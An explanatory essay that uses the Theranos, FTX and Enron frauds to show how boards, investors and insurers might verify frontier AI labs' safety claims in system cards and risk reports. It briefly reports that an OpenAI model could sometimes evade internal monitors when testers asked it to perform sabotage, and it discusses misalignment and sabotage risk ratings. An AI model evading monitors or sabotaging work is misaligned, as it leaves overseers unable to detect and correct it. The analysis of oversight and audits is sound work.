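# What fraud cases teach boards and investors about verifying frontier AI labs' safety claims

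## What do frontier AI labs claim about safety, and who relies on it?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best. The labs run most of the tests on their own models, decide whether the results permit a release, and write the public account of what they found. Nearly everyone else who makes decisions about the models starts from that account.

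Outsiders have long had to trust what companies say about themselves, and sometimes that trust has been badly misplaced. Theranos sold blood tests that did not work as described. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX misused its customers' deposits, the energy company Enron hid its debts, and the German payments company Wirecard reported cash that did not exist. In each case, people whose job was to check the company's claims let false ones through, and courts and investigators have since worked out how. The four cases are therefore useful for studying how checking fails, but they are not evidence that any AI lab has deceived anyone.

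### What the labs publish

A safety framework is a lab's published policy that commits it to particular protections if tests show that a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. OpenAI, for example, places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if the model, with no human help, can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other rules.

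A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for the general public, while Mythos has looser ones for vetted users. The card covers topics including weapons-related knowledge, hacking and the model's honesty under pressure. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house.

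A risk report is a periodic document in which a lab argues how large the catastrophic risk from its models is. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the current version of its policy, and the company plans a new one every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which covers a single release, the risk report covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and weighs protections as well as capabilities. Anthropic rated both the risk of sabotage by its own models and the risk that they would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". The rating was "very low" for automated research and development and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons.

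### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a lab's statement about what its model can do, which protections are in place, which procedures its staff followed, or how much risk remains. Evidence that settles one of these kinds of claim can be nearly irrelevant to another, so they are worth considering separately.

When a lab makes a capability claim, it usually states an upper limit on what its model can do. In the September card, Anthropic judges that its model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but that it "falls short of the CB-2 threshold for functionally replacing rare expert talent". Such talent is the scarce resource in developing new weapons. One convincing demonstration would refute this claim, but no single test result could prove it, because a model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too little time or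 too few tools. Support for the claim therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, including whether they used a version that does not refuse dangerous requests and whether they had real expertise. Anthropic holds its judgement "with some uncertainty".

A lab's claim that its models fall below a risk threshold can also become outdated. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessors below Critical for cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, presented GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach that level.

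Safeguard claims describe the measures meant to keep a capable model from being used for harm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November launch page for its newest models, states that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse", and gives this as the reason the company can offer the model to all users. The release decision therefore depends on this claim. Skilled testers check it by trying to get forbidden answers from the model and recording how often they succeed and how long it takes.

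Besides attacking the filter, a check has to confirm that the filter is on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Finding that gap required tracing which traffic passed through the filter, because attacking the filter would not have revealed it.

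On a Transparency Hub page about company practice, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic writes, "Before releasing new models, we conduct thorough testing to identify potential risks." This is a claim about procedure, and procedures leave records: dated test logs, release checklists, sign-offs, and proof that the version tested was the version shipped. Ordinary auditors are most familiar with this kind of claim, but they can check it only if it is specific. "Thorough" is too vague, because nobody can say what record would show that testing fell short of it. OpenAI makes a more specific claim about Astra, describing "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which means that staff could not start using the model until it had passed tests of whether it behaves as intended. A single log entry showing earlier use would prove that claim false. But a true procedure claim is little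 evidence of safety by itself, because a lab can run every test it promised and find that its model is dangerous.

The risk conclusion is the hardest claim to check. In September, Anthropic wrote of misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, that "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". No single observation short of a catastrophe bears directly on this assessment. A year without one would be 99.9% likely if the yearly chance were one in a thousand, and still 90% likely if it were one in ten.

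Readers can examine the argument for the misalignment rating in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The rating rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's list of threats is good enough. If any of the eight fails, the rating loses support but could still be correct.

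A reviewer can also accept a lab's conclusion about risk without accepting its claims about capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined a different part of the same document in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

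### Who relies on the claims, and what they can see

A lab's directors have to decide whether a release should go ahead. Anthropic uses its risk reports to set out whether it should continue developing and deploying its models. It shares them with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect board members. Directors are better placed than any outsider to check a lab's safety claims because they can ask for the logs and question the people who ran the tests, but if they don't ask, they are relying on management's description of its own work.

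Investors use labs' safety claims to price shares. After a safety failure, a lab could lose customers, lose permission to release its models or owe large sums in court, so claims about safeguards affect estimates of its future earnings. Investors can read the labs' published documents and, in Anthropic's case, a share prospectus. The prospectus warns that models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, according to the Associated Press report *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

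Business customers deciding whether to build a model into their own products see the system card, the launch page and some certificates. Anthropic, for instance, is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. That certification does not establish that a given model is safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that these customers face legal risk themselves, because nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying frontier AI. A court may later find that a decision was negligent even if it looked sensible at the time.

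Insurers must price the risk or decline to cover it. Brundage and colleagues report that some exclude AI-related harm altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly described. Unlike fire or theft insurers, who can work from loss records, insurers of frontier labs have few past losses to draw on and little standardised information about how the labs differ.

Governments sometimes see more than the public does. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Lawmakers and regulators without that access have to write to the labs. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, concerns incidents during the company's model evaluations, the earliest of which went unnoticed for about three months. The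 letter is severely critical, but its facts about when that incident happened and how long it lasted came from Anthropic, and the sentence that dates the incident begins "By your account".

### Self-report, assurance and audit

Most of what these readers see is self-reported, meaning that the lab a claim is about also produced, selected and published the evidence for it. Self-reports can be candid. For example, OpenAI volunteered that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to perform sabotage. Such admissions give readers some reason to believe the rest of a report, but readers still can't know from them what the company left out. Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely give enough detail to establish the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

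Brundage and colleagues propose treating a lab's system card as the counterpart of a company's financial statements, the formal account of what it earns, owns and owes. The lab's arrangements for safety, security and tracking its use of computing power then correspond to internal controls, the routines a company uses to keep its figures right. A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside auditor then examines the underlying records and publishes an opinion on whether the statements are fair. On this comparison, a lab that publishes a system card has done only the managers' part. Outside testers contribute to the cards, but the lab reports their findings in its own document, which falls well short of a separate opinion on the whole card.

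Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then tells others how far they can rely on them. Assurance is the confidence that the examination justifies. The degree of assurance depends on what the auditor looked at, how much access the company gave and which methods the auditor used. Their paper proposes a four-step scale of assurance for AI labs.

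A claim that outsiders have reviewed a document therefore means little unless readers know what the reviewers saw. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning but can't find a test log that contradicts the text.

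### Fraud, error and other ways a claim can fall short

A safety claim can mislead readers without anyone having lied, most simply through honest error. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the system card for an earlier pair of models because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" where the detailed section had "very low", an error that had made the company look worse. Errors can also occur in the work that a document describes. In an April 2026 risk update for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic reported mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant risks at that model's level of capability, but wrote that they showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

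In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. The reviewers in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, who had seen some non-public material, wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." They objected to the rigour of the analysis, which does not imply that the conclusion is false or that anyone was dishonest.

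No evidence could count against vague promotional language. Anthropic (2026) says in its Public Benefit Report that its charter is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...", but an investor cannot check "responsibly". In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that she would not expect anyone to take its progress on faith. That seems right, and investors have to look beyond this kind of language for claims they can check.

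Labs also withdraw or rewrite some of their promises. A safety framework is largely a set of statements about what the company will do, and a sincere statement can be out of date a year later. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and its August *Risk Report* lists further changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. A changed promise does not show that the original was a lie, but anyone who relied on the old wording has to find out what replaced it. Revising an estimate is different from changing a promise, because an honest forecaster revises estimates when new evidence arrives. Anthropic attributes its move from "very low" to "low" to uncertainty following incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

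Fraud is a knowing or reckless falsehood that harms those who rely on it. It differs from error in the speaker's state of mind, which a system card cannot show. "We tested the model before release" reads the same whether the writer is right, mistaken or lying. A checker who takes the company's documents as given may still catch a mistake, because only a dishonest company has reason to make its records agree with a false statement. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect the quicker and cheaper kinds of audit to find some errors but to be much less likely to find deliberate deception, because detecting it requires evidence that the company did not prepare.

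## How did Theranos and FTX raise money without a test of their main claims?

Theranos and FTX each raised money on a central claim that was false and that an outsider could have tested in days. Theranos told investors that its own machine could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood. FTX told customers and investors that customers' money was safe and that its founder's trading firm got no special treatment on the exchange. Many backers had enough money at stake to insist on a test, and a few people asked for one, but the deals went ahead when the company refused or offered something else.

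### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and ran it with Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, its president. The SEC (2018), the US securities regulator, alleged in a complaint that Holmes and Theranos raised more than $700 million from late 2013 to 2015 by falsely suggesting they had a portable blood analyser ready for commercial use. Investors valued the company at about $9 billion. Holmes and Theranos settled without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC press release, 2018). A jury later convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

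According to the SEC, Theranos offered patients more than 200 tests and ran about 12 of them on its own device, an older model limited to one kind of chemistry. It ran another 50 to 60 on other manufacturers' machines, which its engineers had modified to accept finger-prick samples. It ran the rest on standard laboratory equipment or sent the blood to outside laboratories. The miniLab, the newer device that Holmes promoted to investors, never processed a patient's sample in the company's clinical laboratory.

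Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant whom the pharmacy chain Walgreens hired in 2010, proposed a simple test of Theranos's technology. According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), he wanted to take blood from fifty patients and compare Theranos's results with those of Stanford's hospital. Holmes declined and refused to let Hunter see the laboratory. Carreyrou reports that an executive at Walgreens was unwilling to drop the deal for fear that Walgreens's rival CVS would sign one and the technology would turn out to be real.

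By 2013, Hunter's comparison would no longer have been enough by itself. Theranos was by then running samples on other companies' machines, so its results could have matched the hospital's even if its own device didn't work. Someone would also have had to trace the samples to the machine that tested them.

Walgreens instead accepted evidence that Theranos had prepared. Holmes sent Walgreens three reports for due diligence, the checks that a buyer or investor makes before committing money. One carried Pfizer's logo. Theranos had sent the same report to Pfizer in 2008, when it was asking Pfizer for money. Shane Weber, who assessed Theranos for Pfizer in 2009, testified that he found nothing in Theranos's tests of "diagnostic or clinical interest to Pfizer", Courthouse News reported.

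Another report carried the logo of the drug company Schering-Plough, but Theranos had written it. The original version had no logo and called the method accurate and precise. The version Theranos sent to Walgreens had the logo and called the method *more* accurate and precise than the best existing ones. Constance Cullen, a Schering-Plough scientist, testified that her company had reached no conclusion about the technology, partly because Holmes was "cagey" with her answers, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper. Fortune (2021) reported that Walgreens' former finance chief, Wade Miquelon, testified that the research had impressed the company and that nobody had noticed that the name of Schering-Plough's research institute was misspelled. A phone call to either drug company would have shown who wrote the reports. Walgreens eventually put $140 million into Theranos.

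Walgreens executives also thought they had seen the technology work. In the summer of 2013, Theranos staff pricked the executives' fingers in a room where Holmes had told staff to set out the company's own devices, but the company ran part of the testing on modified third-party machines. Holmes also had staff fill a room in the clinical laboratory with miniLabs, though they were fit only for research, and led the executives through it.

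Steve Burd, the former chief executive of the supermarket chain Safeway, told the court that the company spent at least 100 hours on due diligence. He had also heard from experts at Johns Hopkins University that they could not keep Theranos's machine long enough to validate it, according to Axios' *Theranos trial reveals investors' questionable due diligence* (2021). Their remark meant that it was still unclear whether the blood test worked, and an investigator can spend 100 hours on contracts and forecasts without finding out. When Safeway's general counsel asked about a rumour of technical trouble, Holmes and Balwani told him there was no such trouble.

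### The DeVos family's $100 million

The DeVos family office invested in Theranos in 2014. Bloomberg (2021) reported that Lisa Peterson, who handled the deal, testified that Holmes was "hand-picking five or six private families", and that the family received thick binders of material, a long tour and an on-site blood test for one member, Cheri DeVos. Peterson did not think DeVos ever got her results. The family had talked about investing $50 million, but at the meeting Holmes mentioned that other families were putting in $100 million. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, the DeVoses decided to do the same.

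Peterson did not press Walgreens about its partnership with Theranos. She said in court that if she had probed too deeply, "we wouldn't be invited back to invest", according to Bloomberg. Holmes's lawyer pointed out that the supposed Pfizer report had Theranos's address and website at the foot of every page. He also noted that the website disclosed that Theranos tested Walgreens customers' blood in its own laboratory, not in the stores. Peterson answered that she had not recognised the address and that the family had also relied on what it heard. She could have found both facts with little effort, but the false statements to investors were false whether or not she checked them, and the jury convicted Holmes.

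In a parallel complaint against Balwani, the SEC (2018) set out several other claims that investors could have checked without knowing anything about blood chemistry:

| What Theranos told investors | What the SEC alleged | A cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| The US military had used its technology in Afghanistan and on medical helicopters | The military used it in one burn study, and three contracts brought in about $300,000 | Ask for the contracts |
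| Revenue would exceed $100 million in 2014 | Revenue was little more than $100,000 | Ask for bank statements for the year so far |
| It was applying voluntarily for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA had told it that approval or clearance was necessary | Ask for the FDA's letters |
| It would be in 800 or 900 Walgreens stores by the end of 2015 | In August 2014 the companies were discussing a cut in that year's expansion from 500 stores to 200 | Ask Walgreens |

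The revenue claim was off by a factor of about a thousand, and Theranos was giving different audiences different accounts of its finances. In October 2014 Balwani gave potential investors revenue projections of $120 million to $140 million for the year, and argued that the projections deserved confidence partly because nine months had already passed. The same month, he told potential insurers that Theranos was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A firm that Theranos had hired to value its shares was working from a revenue forecast of about $1 million. An investor who asked for the insurers' or the valuation firm's papers would have seen the contradiction.

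Pat Mendenhall, an early Theranos investor who testified against Balwani, later vowed never again to invest in a company without audited financials. When EconLog (2022) quoted him approvingly, a reader objected that the problem was the machines, which an ordinary audit would not have tested. The reader was right that audited accounts would not have shown whether the machines worked. But they would have shown investors that Theranos had almost no revenue, which should have made them wonder why it had so few paying customers if the machines worked as claimed.

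Theranos's board might have asked for a test. It included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former senators and retired military commanders. Two members had medical backgrounds, but none had spent a career running a clinical laboratory. According to a news report reproduced by the blog Superpunch (2018), General Jim Mattis pushed for the military to use Theranos's technology while he led US Central Command, whose area includes Afghanistan, and later joined the board. He was well placed to know that troops in Afghanistan were not using the device, but he could not have corrected what Holmes was telling investors unless somebody showed it to him.

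Former employees and a *Wall Street Journal* investigation exposed the problems in 2015, and Theranos closed its clinical laboratories in 2016 after regulators inspected them. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani in separate trials in 2022. An appeals court upheld both convictions and an order to repay $452 million (Judge Nguyen, 2025, *USA v. Holmes*). In autumn 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal against his conviction and sentence of nearly 13 years, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes has had her sentence reduced (Adams, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Prison Release After Trump Plea*). She has approval to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid (2026), *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*.

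### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that held customers' money and coins and let them trade. Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded it in 2019, also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, owned the rest. In January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion. Their investment depended on customers continuing to trust the exchange with deposits, so FTX's most important claims were that it still had the deposits and that Alameda could not take them.

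FTX let customers trade with borrowed money and relied on software to contain the losses. Suppose a customer puts up $100 and borrows $400 to buy $500 of bitcoin. If the price falls 15%, the customer has lost $75. A further fall of about 6% would use up the remaining $25, and the exchange, and eventually its other customers, would bear any loss beyond that. To prevent this, the software monitors every account and sells the bitcoin before the customer's money runs out, a process called liquidation. FTX advertised its automatic liquidation as a reason to trust the exchange.

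At Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, Wang described how Alameda escaped these rules:

1. In 2019, on Bankman-Fried's instructions, Wang and the engineer Nishad Singh added a setting to FTX's code called "allow_negative". An account with this setting could fall below zero.
2. They switched it on for Alameda. Around the same time, Bankman-Fried wrote publicly that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's.
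3. FTX gave Alameda a line of credit that eventually reached $65 billion, far more than the exchange could have lent from its own money.
4. The liquidation software left Alameda's account alone, however large its losses became.

With these privileges, Alameda could withdraw dollars or coins it did not own, which could only come from other customers' deposits. Alameda also received customers' money directly. For a time FTX had trouble getting its own bank accounts, so customers who wired dollars to the exchange were paying into accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX credited the customers' balances on screen, while Alameda held and spent the cash.

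FTX had audited accounts. John J. Ray III, who took charge when the company entered bankruptcy in November 2022, wrote in his first declaration to the court that one firm had audited the US business and another the international exchange. To his knowledge, nobody had audited Alameda. Auditors of financial statements sample transactions and confirm large balances, but they do not normally search a trading system's source code for a permission that applies to one account.

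That is a weaker excuse than it seems, because auditing standards require particular attention to dealings between companies with the same owner. The securities regulator later accused Prager Metis, which audited the international exchange, of failing to understand the extra risk in FTX's relationship with Alameda. The firm settled in 2024 without admitting or denying the charges. A better audit might have found Alameda's debt, but probably not the setting that let Alameda accumulate it.

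An engineer with read access to FTX's database could have found the setting in minutes by listing every account that could go negative or was exempt from liquidation. An accountant could also have tested the claim by adding up what FTX owed its customers at a given moment and comparing the total with the coins and cash it controlled. Large investors could have required either check before investing.

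Some FTX investors asked about Alameda. Matt Huang, co-founder of the investment firm Paradigm, which put in $278 million, testified that he had asked whether Alameda received preferential treatment and was told that it did not. He also worried that FTX lacked a proper board. Bankman-Fried told him that he did not want investors as directors but would eventually appoint experts, and Paradigm invested anyway. Huang had asked the right question, but he asked the person with the strongest reason to give a false answer, and he could not check the answer from what he was told.

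The venture capital firm Sequoia invested about $214 million in FTX. When it wrote the stake down to zero in November 2022, it told its own investors that its diligence had been rigorous and that FTX had made about $1 billion in revenue and more than $250 million in operating income in 2021. Investors usually rely on such figures when deciding whether to buy into a growing company. But an exchange can earn good fees while someone takes its customers' deposits, so FTX's earnings were no evidence that the deposits were safe.

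A working board could have asked for the missing check, but Ray wrote that many companies in the FTX group had never held a board meeting. Ray, who had earlier managed Enron after its collapse, also wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". His list of unacceptable practices included "the secret exemption of Alameda" from parts of FTX's liquidation system.

FTX's customers eventually tested its claims themselves by asking for their money back. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. A rival exchange announced that it would sell its holding of the token, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The sentencing judge put customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3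 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years. On 12 June, the Second Circuit upheld his conviction in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), and he applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, as Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reported.

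Sam Bankman-Fried has argued that FTX was solvent all along. Some of its investments did rise in value after the collapse, including $500 million that the group had put into Anthropic, and the writer Molly White notes that these gains substantially helped to repay customers. She also explains that they did not help him on appeal, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person can commit fraud by using a material misstatement to trick someone into a deal, whether or not the person meant to cause a loss. The false statement was that deposits were safe at the exchange, and later profits on investments bought with those deposits could not make it true.

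### Would an honest start-up have looked any different?

Much of what looks damning about these companies in hindsight is normal among start-ups. Most start-ups are secretive and most show visitors their product at its best, but most are also honest. Secrecy is therefore weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 1% of start-ups are frauds, and that all of the frauds and 90% of the honest companies are secretive. Learning that a start-up is secretive then raises the chance that it is a fraud from 1% to only about 1.1%.

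Refusing an easy test can be more informative. If every fraud would refuse and only one honest company in ten would, a refusal raises the same chance of fraud to about 9%. These numbers are made up, but the inference does depend on how often honest companies refuse, which depends on how much effort the test takes and what it would disclose. Hunter's comparison would have required some blood samples and a little time, and it would have disclosed nothing about how Theranos's device worked. A list of FTX accounts exempt from liquidation would have revealed no trading strategy. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep a competitor's engineer from inspecting the inside of a machine, but a poor reason to refuse a comparison of the machine's results.

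Honest companies sometimes refuse a test for convenience, especially when many investors want to invest. If half of honest companies would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of fraud only to about 2%. Popular companies are therefore hard to judge, because a refusal from them is the weakest evidence of fraud. But whatever the reason for the refusal, an investor who gets no test has no evidence for the claim, and can decline to invest for that reason without accusing anyone of fraud.

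The fear of missing out that Peterson described was partly reasonable, because good deals do go to investors who move quickly and make little trouble. A fund that puts 1% of its money into each of a hundred companies can lose no more than 1% on any of them, and a single success may pay for all the failures, so it may sensibly do fewer checks. Walgreens had less excuse. It and Safeway had negotiated ways out of their agreements with Theranos, which Axios took as a possible sign of doubt, but those clauses did not protect patients who received wrong results.

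Relying on earlier investors can also be sensible because it avoids repeating the same work, but it fails when nobody did that work. Theranos's investors relied on Walgreens, which had relied on reports that seemed to come from drug companies but that Theranos had written. The binders also contained magazine profiles based on interviews with Holmes. Investors who treated Walgreens, Pfizer and the press as three independent sources were therefore relying on Theranos for all three.

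Investors also heard much more about who had backed a company than about who had turned it down. Weber's unfavourable verdict stayed within Pfizer, and a reader of the EconLog post recalled a colleague who had turned down a second meeting with Theranos years earlier because he did not understand the technology. When Holmes told the DeVoses that other families were investing $100 million, it would have been useful to ask what those families had tested and whether they would share the results.

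Demonstrations raise a similar problem, because the seller stages them and an honest one can look the same as a dishonest one. The buyer can make a demonstration informative by choosing the sample, watching the whole test and keeping some of the sample for another laboratory. Trying the product as an ordinary customer is less reliable if the company knows who the buyer is. Some prospective Theranos investors chose their own tests and took a doctor's order to a Walgreens store they had picked. Theranos knew who they were, and Holmes told staff to remove any tests that the company could not do from a finger prick.

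Many honest start-ups also recruit famous directors, usually for their contacts, so a famous board gives outsiders no reason to think that the directors have checked the product. FTX raised its money without a functioning board, so its investors evidently did not consider one essential. At Theranos, Holmes persuaded the board and shareholders in early 2014 to create a class of shares for her alone, with 100 votes each. She gave the shareholders only a few days to consider it. Afterwards she held more than 99% of the votes. A director could still ask for a test, or resign if she refused, but could not win a shareholder vote to force one.

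## Why did auditors, directors and regulators miss Enron and Wirecard?

Theranos and FTX raised money without having their main claims tested, but auditors checked Enron and Wirecard every year. Enron, a Texas energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Wirecard, which processed card payments for merchants, belonged to the DAX, Germany's index of leading shares, when it collapsed in June 2020. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, EY audited Wirecard, and both firms approved accounts that turned out to be wrong by very large amounts.

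### How a 3% investor kept debt and losses off Enron's books

Enron's trading business depended on a good credit rating. Its new power plants and pipelines took years to earn money, so borrowing to build them put the rating at risk. Its managers turned to special-purpose entities (SPEs), which are companies or partnerships set up for one narrow job, such as owning a single plant. SPEs are legal and common, but a company normally has to include in its accounts any entity it controls.

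*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, explains that Enron could leave a special purpose entity (SPE) out of its consolidated accounts if two conditions were met. An independent owner had to invest an amount equal to at least 3% of the SPE's assets and keep that money at risk throughout. The same owner had to control the SPE.

Suppose Enron owns a power plant worth $100 million and owes $100 million on it. It sells the plant to a special-purpose entity (SPE), which borrows $97 million from a bank and takes $3 million from an outside investor. Enron uses the proceeds to repay its loan, and both the plant and the debt leave its balance sheet. If the sale is genuine, the balance sheet is accurate. But if Enron has guaranteed the SPE's bank loan and the plant's value falls to $60 million, the investor loses $3 million and Enron has to cover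 the other $37 million. Enron has kept nearly all the risk, but its balance sheet shows none of the debt.

Enron hid losses in a similar way. It held shares in other companies and had to report a loss when their value fell. Suppose it held $100 million of these shares, an SPE promised to cover any fall in their value, and they dropped to $40 million. Enron would record a $60 million loss and a $60 million claim on the SPE, so its profit wouldn't change. This is an ordinary hedge if the SPE can pay with money from outside Enron. But the SPEs known as the Raptors held mostly Enron's own stock. If the SPE in the example held $80 million of Enron stock and that stock halved in value, it would have only $40 million to pay the $60 million it owed. Even that $40 million would come at the expense of Enron's shareholders.

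According to Powers and colleagues, the Raptors supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000.

Chewco, an earlier SPE, shows how an auditor could approve an SPE that broke the rules. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy the Californian pension fund CalPERS out of a partnership called JEDI for $383 million. It needed a new independent partner to keep JEDI's debt off its balance sheet, so it helped Michael Kopper, an employee in its finance department, to set up Chewco. Chewco needed outside equity of 3% of the $383 million, or about $11.5 million. Enron and Kopper found no outside investor, and nearly all of that sum came from Barclays, under documents that let the bank treat the money as a loan and Enron treat it as equity. Barclays then insisted on $6.6 million in cash as security, so at most $4.9 million, or 1.3% of the $383 million,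 was at risk.

When Enron corrected its accounts in 2001, it had to include both Chewco and JEDI. This added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and cut that year's $105 million profit by $28 million.

Andersen had reviewed the deal at the time. Its chief executive later told Congress that the firm knew $11.4 million had come from a large bank but did not know about the cash security. Andersen could have asked Barclays through direct confirmation, in which an independent party answers the auditor's question without the client handling the answer. The wording of the question matters as much as getting the answer directly. Barclays would truthfully have confirmed that it had paid in $11.4 million, and only a further question about security would have exposed the problem.

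Powers and colleagues could not establish whether carelessness or self-interest caused Chewco's shortfall, partly because Kopper and Andersen did not answer their questions about it. Andersen (2002) called the charge that it had refused to cooperate "completely false" and admitted an error of judgement about one of the entities.

### What Enron's directors knew

Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, wanted to run partnerships, named LJM, that would buy assets from Enron and provide the outside money for its SPEs. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a company that did business with Enron, but the board approved three waivers for him in 1999 and 2000. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) reports that directors received the papers for the first waiver by fax three days ahead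 and approved it in a one-hour telephone meeting that also dealt with a share split, a new company jet and a power plant in the Middle East.

The directors knew that Fastow would have a conflict of interest, and they relied on controls to contain it. Senior officers were to approve each deal, and board committees were to review them. In February 2000 the audit committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on its first annual review, working from a single sheet that listed eight deals, each with a rough value and a description of no more than ten words. The next year's list ran to two pages. No committee member ever asked for the approval forms, which were usually only a few pages long. If they had, they would have found that some deals had no form and that other forms lacked signatures.

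The largest entry on the second list, for $127 million, was "Raptors I, II, III, IV", yet the directors later insisted that they had known of only three Raptors.

In May 2000 the finance committee heard that Fastow's second partnership had produced more than $2 billion in cash flow for Enron in six months. It also heard that he spent three hours a week on the partnerships, but nobody asked how he did it. That October the committee requested a review of what he was earning. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked Enron's pay officer for the outside income of all the top executives. He did not name Fastow, to avoid gossip, and he let the matter drop when no figures came. When he and another director telephoned Fastow a year later, after press reports, Fastow said he had made $45 million, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in his notes.

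All 13 directors whom the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed denied that they had failed in their duty. They said management and Andersen had kept things from them, which was partly true. For example, nobody told them that Fastow's partnership would get its $30 million back from each Raptor within six months, plus about $10 million. It is also easier in hindsight to pick a dozen warnings out of years of board papers.

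But the directors could see at the time what the Raptors were for. When the finance committee first considered them, Enron's corporate secretary wrote in her notes: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility." In other words, the hedge would protect Enron's reported profit without reducing its economic risk. Five months later, the committee saw a chart showing that entities outside Enron's accounts held $27 billion of its $60 billion in assets, and no director objected.

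### Why Andersen kept its doubts to itself

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also helped design the special purpose entities whose accounting its auditors then had to judge. Powers and colleagues put Andersen's bills for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships at $5.7 million, on top of the regular audit fees.

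Enron called this "an integrated audit", and the chairman of its audit committee thought it an advantage to have Andersen involved from the start. An auditor who knows a business well can understand a complicated deal sooner. But Andersen would also have had to tell Enron that the structures Andersen had been paid to design did not work, and risk losing a client worth $1 million a week.

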